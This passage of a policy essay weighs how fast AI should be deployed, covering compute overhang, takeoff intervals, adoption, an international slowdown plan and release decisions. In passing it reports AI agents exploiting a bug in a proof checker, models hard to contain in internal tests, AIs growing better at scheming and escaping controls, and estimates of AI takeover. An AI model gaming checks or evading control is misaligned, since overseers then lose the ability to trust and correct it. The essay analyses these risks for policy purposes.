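Altman also set limits on this strategy in the essay. He expected the final stages to go quickly even if the transition started slowly, and thought AGI developers might have to agree to slow down at critical points. He wrote that OpenAI would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, and he listed accelerating an unsafe race among the harms.

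Hadshar and Lintz (2023) reconstruct the reasoning of OpenAI's leaders in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, though they had no contact with those leaders and did not fully accept the argument. They agree that a late AGI followed by a slow takeoff would be even better, since people would have more time both before and during the takeoff. The case for an early AGI depends on a slow takeoff being less likely later.

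They give two main reasons why it might be. The few companies then at the frontier were all Western and mostly willing to discuss the risks, and a larger, more varied group would find it harder to agree to slow down. The compute overhang might also grow through better chips, a sudden rise in funding, or a ban on large training runs that someone later lifts.

The argument then holds only if time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. Hadshar and Lintz think it is, because researchers can experiment on very powerful systems and governments usually write rules in response to something they can see. The early path must also be survivable. They were least sure of this step, which depends largely on how hard it is to make AI do what people want.

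Hadshar and Lintz extend this reasoning to model releases. If one company holds a model back, another may release a similar one later, and the public then sees a bigger jump in ability. This supports releasing models steadily, but it does not show that steady release delays superintelligence.

### Objections and replies

#### Companies cannot choose a slow takeoff

One commenter on the reconstruction objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, and that a company can bring AGI forward but cannot simply decide that the next stage will be slow. In reply, a co-author agreed that nobody can straightforwardly choose a slow takeoff and that companies probably have more control over when AGI arrives. This is a serious problem for the argument, because a company that follows it is sure to lose time before AGI and may gain none afterwards.

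Another commenter defended acceleration as a bet across two equally likely worlds. In the first, the technology allows a fast takeoff and AI is very hard to make safe, so humanity's chance of survival is 1% without acceleration and 0% with it. In the second, overhangs matter a lot and safety is merely tricky, so acceleration raises the chance from 5% to 50%. Averaged over both worlds, the chance of survival is 25% with acceleration and 3% without.

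The bet is formally sound, but its result depends almost entirely on the invented jump from 5% to 50%. If acceleration raised the chance in the second world to only 6%, the two policies would do equally well.

A third commenter pointed out that AI tools already speed up AI research. If companies waited to deploy any of them until they could build a superintelligence, the world would have more time overall, but less of it while powerful systems existed. Hadshar and Lintz can accept this, since their argument was about trading more early time for less later time.

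#### AI creates the demand for chips

The overhang argument depends on chip progress continuing while AI developers wait. Critics answer that AI is now a major reason companies build chip factories, so a slower AI industry would also mean fewer chips.

The size of the overhang depends heavily on whether spending on chips keeps growing during a delay. If developers waited two years, better chips alone would raise the computing power they could buy 2.25-fold, using the growth rates from Genewein and colleagues. If spending also kept growing at its usual rate, computing power would rise 14-fold. With effective compute normally growing tenfold a year, the first overhang is worth about four months of progress and the second about 14 months. The delay would still gain about 20 months in the first case and ten in the second, before counting any improvement in algorithms.

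Wide use of existing models makes the larger overhang more likely. If companies stopped building stronger models but kept adding customers, they would keep buying chips that they could later move to research.

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was seeking up to $7 trillion to expand chip production. In Obsolete's *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely wrote that even 1% of that sum would nearly double annual spending on semiconductor manufacturing equipment. More chips would bring AGI closer and enlarge the overhang that Altman had warned about a year earlier.

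*Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) reports that Altman told critics they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substack posts about failure. This does not answer Lovely's point. In a later comment on the LessWrong version of *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, Lovely noted that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025.

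A better reply from defenders of the chip plan is that developers would use new chips as they were produced and learn from each somewhat larger model, so no idle stock would build up. But total computing power would be greater when AGI arrived, and whoever owned that computing power could immediately switch much of it to AI research.

Speeding up AI does not always lengthen the period between transformative AI and superintelligence. If everyone on Earth slept for 20 years, AGI would arrive 20 years later but takeoff would be just as fast, because chips, algorithms and funding would not have changed. To lengthen the period, a developer has to use up the inputs that would otherwise allow a jump in capabilities, without adding to the input that limits progress. If chips are the limiting input, building more of them shortens the period. Spending more to reach transformative AI early has a similar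 drawback, because researchers will have had less time to improve algorithms, leaving more improvements for AI to make during the period.

### The half-year estimate and the break-even rule

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) criticizes the overhang argument, which it attributes to Paul Christiano. A commenter under the post, evidently Christiano because he defends the argument in the first person, considers it very plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring later milestones forward by only half a year. He reasons that investment, chip production, training new researchers and building products all take time, and that a more impressive model speeds them up by less than a year.

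Christiano illustrates this with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. He guesses that if someone had built it in 2010, AI might have reached its early 2023 abilities in about 2018. GPT-3 would have come ten years sooner and the 2023 abilities five years sooner, so the time between them would have grown from about three years to eight.

The same reasoning gives a break-even rule. If transformative AI comes *a* months sooner and the interval grows by *b* months, people lose *a* months beforehand and gain *b* months during the interval. The trade pays only if

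value of a month in the interval / value of an earlier month > a / b

With 12 and 6, a month in the interval must be worth more than two earlier months. Superintelligence then arrives six months sooner.

| Transformative AI arrives sooner by | Superintelligence arrives sooner by | Interval grows by | A month in the interval must be worth more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 6 months | 6 months | 2 earlier months |
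| 12 months | 9 months | 3 months | 4 earlier months |
| 12 months | 11 months | 1 month | 12 earlier months |
| 7 months | 6 months | 1 month | 7 earlier months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 0 | No value is enough |

The fourth row shows why Christiano's estimate is hard to apply here: he was comparing AI's apparent quality today with later milestones in general. If progress slows soon after the initial boost, a 12-month lead might shrink to seven months by the time transformative AI arrives and six by the time of superintelligence. The world would still regain six of the 12 months, but only one of them would fall between transformative AI and superintelligence.

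A commenter on the reconstruction reached the same ratio for a pause. If better chips and better algorithms matter about equally, and a six-month pause stops only algorithms from improving, the pause gains six months now but loses three later. Both estimates are rough guesses, so their agreement is only weak evidence that the ratio is two.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that there is no clear difference between using up an overhang and discovering new abilities. Its example is chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user asks a model to write out its reasoning. According to the post, the method took a few years to spread beyond a small group of users, and AI companies built on it once they knew about it. A commenter replied that the method became popular when models were good enough to benefit from it, so the delay had made almost no difference.

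The trade would also be bad if AI improves by the same percentage each year, because moving it a year ahead would bring every later milestone forward by a full year without lengthening the period. Another comment under the post described preliminary, unpublished work at AI Impacts on past technologies, which suggested that a large advance had no effect on the later rate of progress. The dataset was small and the analysis was not rigorous, but the work comes closer to testing Christiano's assumption than anything offered in its favour.

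Christiano also thought that most safety research was at least ten times less valuable than work done closer to a catastrophe. At a ratio of ten, a 12-month acceleration would be worthwhile if it lengthened the interval by more than about five weeks, though the value of that extra time depends on whether people use it well. But he guessed that faster progress had gone from helpful to harmful around the time of GPT-3, and that overhang only made the harm smaller than it seemed.

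### Slowing research directly

The overhang trade means losing time early and getting some of it back later. A slowdown in research during the interval could lengthen the interval without that early loss.

felipecalerof argues that the timing of a slowdown matters more than its existence. Suppose governments ban large training runs for six months, several years before transformative AI. Chips and algorithms keep improving, so abilities rise unusually fast once the ban ends. The whole curve moves later by less than six months, and the interval is no longer than before. It could be slightly shorter if the catch-up growth continues into it. To lengthen the interval, the limits have to start before it or early in it and stay in place while abilities rise slowly.

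The limits also become harder to enforce the longer they last. As the overhang grows, more groups can afford to exceed the limit, and each would gain more by doing so. felipecalerof therefore prefers a cap that rises gradually to a complete pause. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, also counts an overhang as a drawback of restraint, because accumulated progress could reach a society that has not adapted to it. Carlsmith still thinks governments and companies should try hard to gain the ability to slow down. A company acting alone can gain only as much time as its lead over its competitors.

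In July 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleague Larsen proposed an international deal to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). That would add about nine years to the period, compared with six months from Christiano's overhang trade. But all the major world powers would have to agree to the deal, while a single company can attempt the trade. The deal would slow development, so governments could in principle still adopt existing models rapidly.

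### Does superintelligence need experience from wide use?

If AI has to learn from real work before it can become superintelligent, faster adoption would bring superintelligence closer. Reed (2026) makes this case at length in *The Goodhart Singularity*, but warns readers that the essay is bombastic and sometimes flippant.

Reed begins by observing that AI systems are good at what they have practised. Code is a special case because the text of a program is the work itself. For most jobs, the internet contains advice and commentary but no record of someone doing the work. Training an AI on this material is like training a chess program on commentary without any games. For example, a model can write persuasive strategy advice for the board game Dominion and still play it badly.

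AI companies could try to get around this in three ways, and Reed doubts all of them:

- **Learning more from less data.** This does not help if nobody has recorded the relevant data at all. Reed doubts, for instance, that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would most help Ukraine's army.
- **Simulation.** An AI inside a data centre cannot tell whether its simulation matches reality. Some of the information does not exist until customers respond to a real product, so even a perfect simulator could not produce it.
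- **Learning on the job.** A superhuman learner might pick up each task within moments of starting it. But researchers would need a wide range of real problems to find out which learning method works best.

Some evidence suggests that test scores are a poor substitute for experience. Reed reports that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a programming test. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* adds that AI companies treat popular tests as training goals, so fast-rising scores do not show that models are improving equally fast at everything.

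Reed credits Dwarkesh Patel with an earlier version of the idea, a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion". Narayanan and Kapoor's example of self-driving cars also fits the idea. However, they use the example mainly to explain slow adoption, while Reed treats adoption as a condition for superintelligence.

#### What the claim would mean for the interval

Suppose superintelligence cannot arrive until earlier systems have reached a certain share of their profitable uses. The period must then last at least as long as it takes to reach that share. On the adoption curve used earlier, reaching half takes eight years.

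| Adoption that superintelligence requires | Minimum interval | Minimum interval if adoption is four times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None |
| 10% | 3 years | 9 months |
| 30% | 6.1 years | 18 months |

If superintelligence required a certain level of AI adoption, slow deployment would lengthen the period, and fast deployment would shorten it until research became the bottleneck. Superintelligence also couldn't arrive in a world that had barely adopted AI. If it required 30% adoption, for example, earlier systems would have to reach that level first, however quickly they spread.

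A 1% requirement would make no difference, and AI companies might need only a few cooperative customers in each industry. Reed acknowledges that AI companies could also avoid the need for wide adoption by recreating parts of the economy themselves. They might take over one industry at a time. Releasing the AI may also not be enough, because customers have to agree to share what it learns from their work.

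#### Progress in 2026

The strongest results of 2026 fit part of Reed's argument. AI has advanced extremely fast in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check much of the work. In the study that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents exploited a bug in a proof checker, which shows how training against a flawed measure can go wrong.

But these results count against a strong version of the claim. The mathematician at Anthropic who proved the Riemann hypothesis used an unreleased model, and nobody could have given that model a worked solution to practise on. Models have also improved rapidly while AI assisted only about 6% of American work hours. So progress in the fields that matter most to AI research has not required wide use across the economy, and that research could produce better ways of learning from little experience.

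Patel forecasts expert-level AI in every field by 2030. This could happen even if reaching that level requires experience, but it would leave only about four years to gather that experience.

Reed's claim is most convincing for work in which success depends on customers, voters or the physical world, such as running a large company. The claim matters most if superintelligence is defined as being better than people at nearly everything. A system that could disempower humanity might arrive sooner, without mastering every industry, so a safety team should not count on slow adoption to delay it.

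### Rerunning the adoption forecast

Faster deployment can help earlier systems spread even if it shortens the interval. In the model from the previous section, the effect on adoption depends on the difference between how much sooner earlier systems reach half of their uses and how much sooner superintelligence arrives after transformative AI. The table starts from a two-year interval and shows adoption when superintelligence comes to dominate the economy.

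| Effect of faster deployment | Adoption if superintelligence-driven output doubles every 3 months | Adoption if it doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 13% | 57% |
| Interval 6 months longer | 16% | 62% |
| Halfway point 1 year sooner, same interval | 19% | 67% |
| Halfway point 1 year sooner, interval 6 months shorter | 16% | 62% |
| Halfway point 6 months sooner, interval 1 year shorter | 11% | 52% |

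The second row shows the gain from Christiano's trade if all six months fall in the interval. Helping businesses adopt existing models a year sooner produces a larger gain, and still matches the second row if the extra revenue and experience bring superintelligence six months closer. So for a forecaster who mainly wants to know how far earlier systems will spread, deployment's direct effect on adoption is likely to matter more than its uncertain effect on the interval.

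## Weighing what rapid deployment gains and risks

Faster deployment might lengthen or shorten the period between transformative AI and superintelligence, so the case for it depends largely on its other effects. Supporters expect the benefits of AI to arrive sooner and society to learn from failures while they are still small. Critics expect misuse, job losses and competition to grow faster than institutions can respond.

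### What an earlier start is worth

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, a RAND report, compares two imaginary economies. In one, AI is only a tool that makes human researchers more productive. In the other, firms can also run AI agents that replace workers and do research without supervision. Output in the agent economy is

output = K^0.35 × [A × (H + ω × N)]^0.65

Here K is ordinary capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. One agent does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. Firms add agents by buying computing hardware. Agents also do research, which raises A, although new ideas get harder to find. In the tool economy N is zero, and the human population still limits growth.

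Sytsma simulated the years 2025 to 2045 a thousand times, drawing the uncertain inputs from wide ranges.

| Economy | Average growth per year | Median growth per year | Average output in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| AI tools | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| AI agents | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

Agents add 3.8 percentage points of growth a year on average and 2.6 at the median. By 2045 the agent economy is on average about 3.6 times as large as the tool economy, but extreme simulations account for much of that difference. After twenty years at the median growth rates, the agent economy would be 1.7 times as large. In about 2% of simulations the tool economy grows faster, because the agents are inefficient and computing power is scarce.

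The model assumes that the agents are safe and do what people want. It also leaves out unemployment and political backlash, and it treats agents and people as perfect substitutes. Sytsma therefore presents the results as an upper bound. The safety assumption matters most where the gains are largest. The agent economy's growth advantage reaches 25 percentage points or more by 2045 only if agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, and people would then find it very hard to check what the agents were doing.

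This comparison is between two kinds of AI, so it does not directly measure the value of speed. Sytsma estimates the value of speed separately, by bringing forward the year in which agents can begin to replicate themselves. At a discount rate of 8%, gaining one year is worth 60% of annual GDP at the median, and between 20% and 380% across most simulations. The median is equivalent to about 5% of annual GDP per month, or $1.4 trillion for the United States.

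That is a strong reason to avoid delays that achieve nothing, but a delay can easily be worthwhile if it makes a catastrophe less likely. If a society would give up the equivalent of 60 years of GDP to avoid a catastrophe, a one-year delay is justified if it lowers the probability by more than one percentage point. Sytsma also finds that keeping AI as a tool until 2045 would be worthwhile if the added safety and other benefits were worth 1.2 to 2.8 years of current GDP, which he calls a relatively modest threshold.

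The US government argues that rapid deployment would strengthen the country's position relative to others as well as raise total output. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to the Industrial Revolution, when industrialising countries pulled ahead of others economically. It presents deregulation and new infrastructure as groundwork for American dominance in AI.

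Many of the benefits, however, do not require stronger models. In 2025 AEI, an American think tank, quoted the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick as expecting a decade of major changes in medicine, law and other fields even if AI development stopped at that year's models. Models have improved greatly since then, and most work still does not involve them, so businesses still have a lot to gain from existing systems.

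### Learning from failures

When a weak system fails in public, people can correct the mistake before a stronger system repeats it. Sytsma cites work by the economists Acemoglu and Lensman, who found that gradual adoption of a risky technology can be best because it gives people time to learn about the risks. Their finding supports early use on a small scale, but not necessarily rapid expansion. If a harm takes a year to show up and use doubles every three months, 16 times as many people will be exposed by the time it appears as at the start.

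Lessons from weak systems may also stop applying to strong ones. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander suggests that AIs may become less aligned (less inclined to do what people intend) as they get better at acting independently and at scheming. A company could then learn how to manage an AI that cannot escape its controls and still be unprepared for one that can.

The most informative failures may already be happening out of public view. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that both companies' strongest models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Outsiders would learn little about these problems from a wider release of weaker models.

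There is some evidence that experience with AI leads to a political response. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to support an international effort to pace automated AI development, and that Kokotajlo testified before a Senate subcommittee in September. But the employees may have been reacting to what they saw at work rather than to the public's use of AI.

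### Misuse, defence and dependence

Wide access helps both attackers and defenders. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that the spread of AI systems skilled in hacking and virology would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe. Supporters of release can reply that defenders need the same abilities to find weaknesses before attackers do.

This reply works better for some threats than for others. A company can fix a software flaw on millions of computers within days. A new vaccine takes much longer to test, manufacture and distribute, so the same model could favour defenders in software and attackers in biology. Developers can also give defenders a head start, as Anthropic does by restricting Mythos to approved organisations, but this helps only if the defenders act on what they find before others gain similar abilities.

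Dependence on AI is a problem that develops more slowly. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) worry in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that officials could rely too heavily on AI's judgement, including during a military crisis. Dependence also makes deployment harder to undo. A hospital can easily stop using an AI system that drafts letters, but not one that has replaced the department that wrote them. Most workplaces are still far from that point, since AI assists with few of their working hours.

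### Jobs and institutions

Unemployment insurance, training and tax systems take years to change, so rapid deployment could eliminate jobs before governments adapt. The effect on total employment has been small so far, as the Census Bureau's survey of businesses showed.

Delaying deployment would give governments more time, but it could make the eventual change more abrupt. Suppose AI would otherwise take over 20% of work in ten years, or two percentage points a year. If a government blocks adoption for the first five years while AI keeps improving, and AI then takes over the full 20% in the remaining five, the rate is four points a year. The delay helps only if the government uses it to prepare or if adoption stays gradual afterwards.

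Faster growth could also pay for compensation, but its gains are not shared automatically. Sytsma warns that mass unemployment could cause unrest or a slowdown that the RAND model leaves out. Governments would have to pass the necessary taxes and payments before large numbers of people lost their wages.

### Competition

Many American officials think falling behind China is a bigger danger than moving too fast. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, as saying it is unacceptable for China to outcompete the United States in AI.

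Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race to superintelligence. A rival may win it anyway. Fear of a sudden shift in power could also lead to war, even if no country gains the ability to disarm another. And people could lose control of the AI. They add that China does not yet appear bent on racing, so American efforts to win could provoke the race that officials fear.

AI companies stand to gain from the idea of an AI race. The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page newspaper advertisement saying that America must win the "AI War", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Two months later Wang co-authored the paper with Hendrycks and Schmidt, which warns that one state's bid for dominance in AI could lead rivals to sabotage it. The companies' interest is a reason to examine their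 claims closely, but China could still be a threat.

Competition also limits what one cautious company can achieve. The AI Futures Project expected leading AI companies to be three to nine months apart in 2025, but the actual gap was roughly zero to two months, according to Hamamoto. Holding a model back may therefore gain only a few weeks.

Countries can compete to adopt AI without racing to superintelligence. In testimony to Congress, Beall (2025) called for rapid deployment of American AI in the armed forces and among allies. Beall also said the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived", and that America should be open to a narrow, verifiable deal with China.

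### Choosing which uses to speed up

Selective deployment means speeding up some uses of AI and slowing others. Forethought's argument for it starts from the order in which AI changes the world. Besides the silent explosion and the turbocharged economy, Forethought describes an "epistemics first" path, in which AI first becomes part of how people find information, make decisions and coordinate. People would then understand their situation better by the time they faced more powerful systems, and large-scale agreements that are impractical today might become feasible.

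Forethought thinks people may be able to choose this order in part. Funders can invest in some technologies ahead of others, and governments and companies can encourage or discourage particular uses. Forethought considers a silent explosion unusually dangerous, so it suggests speeding up changes that contribute little to superintelligence but would help society handle it. Also, only people today can influence the earliest changes, while many more people and a huge amount of AI labour will be available to work on later ones.

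The same tools could make matters worse, since an AI that millions of people consult about politics could mislead them as easily as inform them. Forethought therefore recommends finding ways to measure which tools are trustworthy, then encouraging people to use those. It is more confident that the order matters than that it has found the best order.

Selective deployment is harder in practice because leading models are general. A model that helps a health ministry forecast an epidemic can also help an AI company choose its next experiment. Developers can still control access, safeguards, prices and the tools a model can use. For example, a government could pay for forecasting services and repairs to vulnerable software, and a developer could stop the same model from running AI experiments unsupervised. Governments and developers can compare how much a use improves people's ability to handle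 the next system with how much it speeds up that system's arrival.

### Slowing deployment or slowing capability

Limits on deployment, which restrict the use of existing models, have very different results from limits on capability, which restrict the development of stronger ones.

| Policy | Spread of existing models | Arrival of stronger models | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit deployment only | Slower | Little change | A sudden jump when the limits end |
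| Limit capability only | Continues | Later | Evasion by companies or governments |
| Limit both | Slower | Later | Lost benefits and weak public support |

Limiting deployment does little to prevent superintelligence from arriving before anyone can control it, because companies could continue their research in private. It deals more directly with fraud and job losses caused by today's models.

In August 2026 AI Futures Project proposed several ways, described by Hamamoto, for the United States to slow the growth of AI capabilities while keeping AI in use. One is to require companies to use perhaps 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers. Another is to let them automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In September Kokotajlo suggested reducing the share of computing power that leading companies use for AI research from about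 half to about 10%.

Kokotajlo's change would cut research computing power to a fifth. If that computing power otherwise grows 3.75-fold a year, as in the earlier calculation, the cut sets it back by

ln 5 / ln 3.75 ≈ 1.2 years

This is a one-time delay of about 15 months, provided total computing power keeps growing at the same rate. The delay would be shorter if serving more customers brought in money for more chips. A lasting slowdown would require limiting the growth of research computing power as well as its share of the total.

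### AI 2040: Plan A

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a future in which governments hold back superintelligence while weaker AI spreads widely. The project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without intervention, but the United States and China delay it until 2040.

The two governments make their deal in 2029. Companies declare their AI chips, inspectors check the data centres, and all new training pauses, though people can keep using existing models. Research resumes in 2030 under four principles: slow down whenever safety requires it, make almost all AI research public, spread AI across many companies and countries, and keep progress reversible. To keep it reversible, developers rely more on large data centres than on better algorithms, because governments can switch off a data centre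 but cannot recall a published algorithm.

In this plan, AI matches the top human experts in every field by 2035, and the American and Chinese governments then stop further increases in ability. Researchers spend the next five years using these systems to work out how to make stronger ones trustworthy. The plan does not depend on the two countries trusting each other. For example, China builds its new data centres in Canada and America builds its own in Mongolia, so each would lose computing power if it broke the agreement.

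Alexander gives several reasons not to wait much longer. Arms control agreements often collapse within a few decades. A government that hid 1.5% of its chips might gain a decisive advantage after somewhat more than ten years. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let small groups train dangerous systems. The world would also remain exposed to nuclear war and pandemics that a safe superintelligence might prevent.

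Hamamoto reports that Eli Lifland compared the plan with the alternatives. The period in the table runs from AI that automates coding to AI capable of taking over the world.

| Plan | Length of that period | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| C+: American regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
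| C: leading company slows down | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

The first two columns of estimates are Lifland's, and the last gives the range across five of the authors. Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than a race. One reason is the amount of safety work each allows, which he estimates at about a million researcher-years under Plan A and 200 researcher-years in a race.

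A longer wait also carries risks. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the years before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous, because AI could make engineered pandemics or war between great powers more likely. If so, a shorter period could be better. The post finds that medium timelines give the future a higher expected value than short or long ones.

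Lifland's figures show how large that danger would have to be. Ten more years at an added annual risk r cancel the advantage of Plan A if

0.72 × (1 − r)^10 = 0.25

which gives an r of about 10%. That is a very high annual risk of catastrophe. But other authors are more optimistic about a race, with one putting the chance of avoiding takeover at 55%. Against the lowest of their estimates for Plan A, 70%, an added risk of 2.4% a year would be enough. The case for a ten-year delay therefore depends heavily on how likely a fast transition is to go wrong.

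#### The growth figures

Summaries of the scenario can mislead readers about how fast its economy grows. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Rodriguez and Cox describe "economic growth roughly doubling every year". Literally, this means that the growth rate doubles every year, which would raise a rate of 3% to more than 3,000% in ten years. It could also mean that the economy itself doubles every year, which would make it 1,024 times as large after ten years.

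The scenario's own figures are lower. Real GDP grows by about 50% in 2032. A footnote, which a reader quoted below the project's announcement, puts the growth of world GDP during the 2030s at "roughly 200x". The footnote adds the words "orders of magnitude", evidently by mistake. A 200-fold increase over ten years means average growth of

200^(1/10) − 1 ≈ 70% a year

The economy would then double about every 16 months. Growth could still exceed 100% in some years, as Alexander says it does.

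Employment figures also vary. In Rodriguez and Cox, only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, while Hamamoto reports the employment rate falling from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. AI Futures Project has revised the scenario since publication, so anyone quoting a figure should name the version.

#### The economic objection

In *Superintelligence soon*, Pethokoukis (2026) argues that if one key premise of a scenario, in this case an economic one, is plainly absurd, readers can reasonably treat the whole scenario as absurd. According to Hamamoto, Pethokoukis doubts that 50% growth in a single year is realistic and notes that even 50% over five years, or about 8.4% a year, would be extraordinary for a rich country.

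The 2032 growth figure looks too high even compared with fairly optimistic models. In the scenario, AIs and robots do about 20% of labour that year, weighted by economic value. When Potlogea and Ho included obstacles in their simulations, growth was only 12% at twice that level of automation. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected far less growth, even with rapid progress.

Whether a forecast seems believable is a poor test of it, though, because economists and AI researchers find each other's ordinary forecasts ridiculous. A speaker in Epoch AI's *AI in 2040* predicted that economists would call a forecast of 10% annual growth by 2035 insanely high, while AI researchers would call it insanely low.

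The objection weakens some parts of the plan more than others. In the scenario, every American adult receives a dividend of $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, which would be impossible without extraordinary growth. Tracking chips and inspecting data centres do not depend on such growth. However, slower growth would make the deal harder to sell. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group are "not exactly de-growthers", and voters may be less willing to accept limits on AI if the promised abundance does not appear.

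#### Objections to the plan itself

The scenario mixes recommendations with ideas about what could happen, and readers cannot easily tell them apart. The date in the title, for example, could be either. Researchers only begin to trust AIs in 2039, yet people hand AIs much of the control over society in 2040. That leaves citizens little time to understand the change, let alone agree to it. Someone could support the inspections and the pause while wanting a far slower handover with no fixed date.

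The plan also treats rivalry between America and China as the central problem. If both governments come to fear what AI does to their own politics, they might slow down without an elaborate treaty, though talk of an unavoidable race could discourage them from doing so. Domestic rules would also give a later treaty a firmer basis. AI Futures Project moved towards this view in August, when it wrote that it might be good to start with domestic regulation.

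Progress may also be less sudden than the scenario assumes. AI's test scores have risen much faster than its effects on most of the economy, and the same could be true of the next generation. A ten-year agreement to prevent an intelligence explosion would then seem less urgent, though AI's growing role in AI research is a serious reason to expect an explosion.

On LessWrong, one reader of AI Futures Project's announcement objected that limits on data centres would not stop researchers from discovering an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware. The reader wanted to restrict the sharing of research. Someone warned in reply that such secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge risks. Another commenter preferred tight limits on the supply of computing power, which they thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases.

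Publishing research also conflicts with the aim of keeping progress reversible. As a comment on *AI 2040* points out, nobody can withdraw research once it is public, so policies that people can change later may be wiser. Giving inspectors from several countries access first would allow outside checks without making every method public.

### A waiting period between models

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a much shorter delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He also wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training, but opposes a general pause.

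The wait would matter most if AI were improving very quickly. In the earlier example, ten ever-shorter rounds of improvement took about 12 months. Nine waits of 60 to 90 days would add 18 to 27 months, making the whole period two and a half to just over three times as long. AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would add almost seven years. If each round took two years, waits of 60 to 90 days would make little difference.

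These additions are upper limits, because companies could prepare experiments during the wait or improve their models in steps too small to count as "much stronger". The rule would therefore need to measure total improvement since the last approved model. It would also have to apply to every leading company, because a wait of 60 to 90 days is at least as long as the recent gap between them.

Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Established companies can indeed afford compliance more easily than new ones. A rule that covers only the most capable models would reduce this problem, since few new companies can train them.

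### Keeping the strongest models internal

Axios reported in November that some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI want to keep future frontier models for internal use. Other insiders think the companies can fix the safety problems, and some think training should stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back.

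When AI developers' internal models get far ahead of what the public can use, independent researchers cannot test the strongest systems, and governments and forecasters underestimate what AI can do. Security teams have to prepare for attacks they cannot reproduce. A small group of executives and staff also gains abilities that nobody else has, which could become a serious source of power as the models improve. A late release or a theft would also bring the kind of sudden jump in ability that steady releases avoid.

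Releasing a model can still be worse than withholding it. If a developer cannot control a model in a guarded test, giving millions of people access creates many more opportunities for failure. Criminals could use its most dangerous abilities before anyone had prepared a defence. Competitors could speed up their own development by training models on its answers, a method called distillation.

Keeping a model internal protects the public from misuse, but superintelligence may come sooner if the company uses the model to design a successor. Studying the model in isolation, without letting it do AI research, would be safer. The company could also give outside evaluators access and tell governments what the model can do. These measures would recover some of what outsiders lose when a model stays internal, without the risks of a public release.

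### Deciding whether to deploy

A developer or regulator can work through five questions before each significant expansion of access:

1. Which system is it? The answer should cover the abilities of the model without its safeguards, since safeguards can fail, and how well its developers can control it.
2. Which use is it for, and who will use it? Writing software for a hospital, finding flaws in a power grid's computers and designing a new AI model require separate decisions, even if one model does all three.
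3. Can the developer reverse the release? A company can cut off access through its own servers within minutes. It cannot recall a model that people have downloaded, a discovery that others have copied or a workforce that has already gone.
4. What will people learn? A trial should test a specific uncertainty, with someone responsible for detecting failures and the authority to stop it.
5. What will it do to the pace of development? The main things to check are whether the model will work on its successor and whether competitors can copy it.

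Some of the questions matter more than others. If a system could cause a catastrophe and the developer cannot reverse its release, useful lessons and earlier profits do not justify releasing it. If the possible harm is limited and access is easy to withdraw, waiting for certainty gives up benefits and information. The table applies the questions to four hypothetical cases.

| Case | Can the developer reverse it? | What people learn | Effect on the pace | Reasonable decision |
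|---|---|---|---|---|
| A well-tested model helps hospital staff with records | Yes, while staff can still do the work | Which errors and rules matter in practice | Small, mainly through revenue | Start now and expand in stages |
| A strong model finds security flaws | Partly, because users keep what they find | Which flaws defenders can fix in time | Small if it cannot do AI research | Give approved defenders access first |
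| An unreleased model automates AI research | Partly, because its discoveries remain | Little, unless outsiders can inspect the work | Large | Wait for outside tests and limit its use |
| A company publishes its strongest model for download | No | A great deal, but too late to withdraw it | Possibly large, as others build on it | Hold it back until defences are ready |

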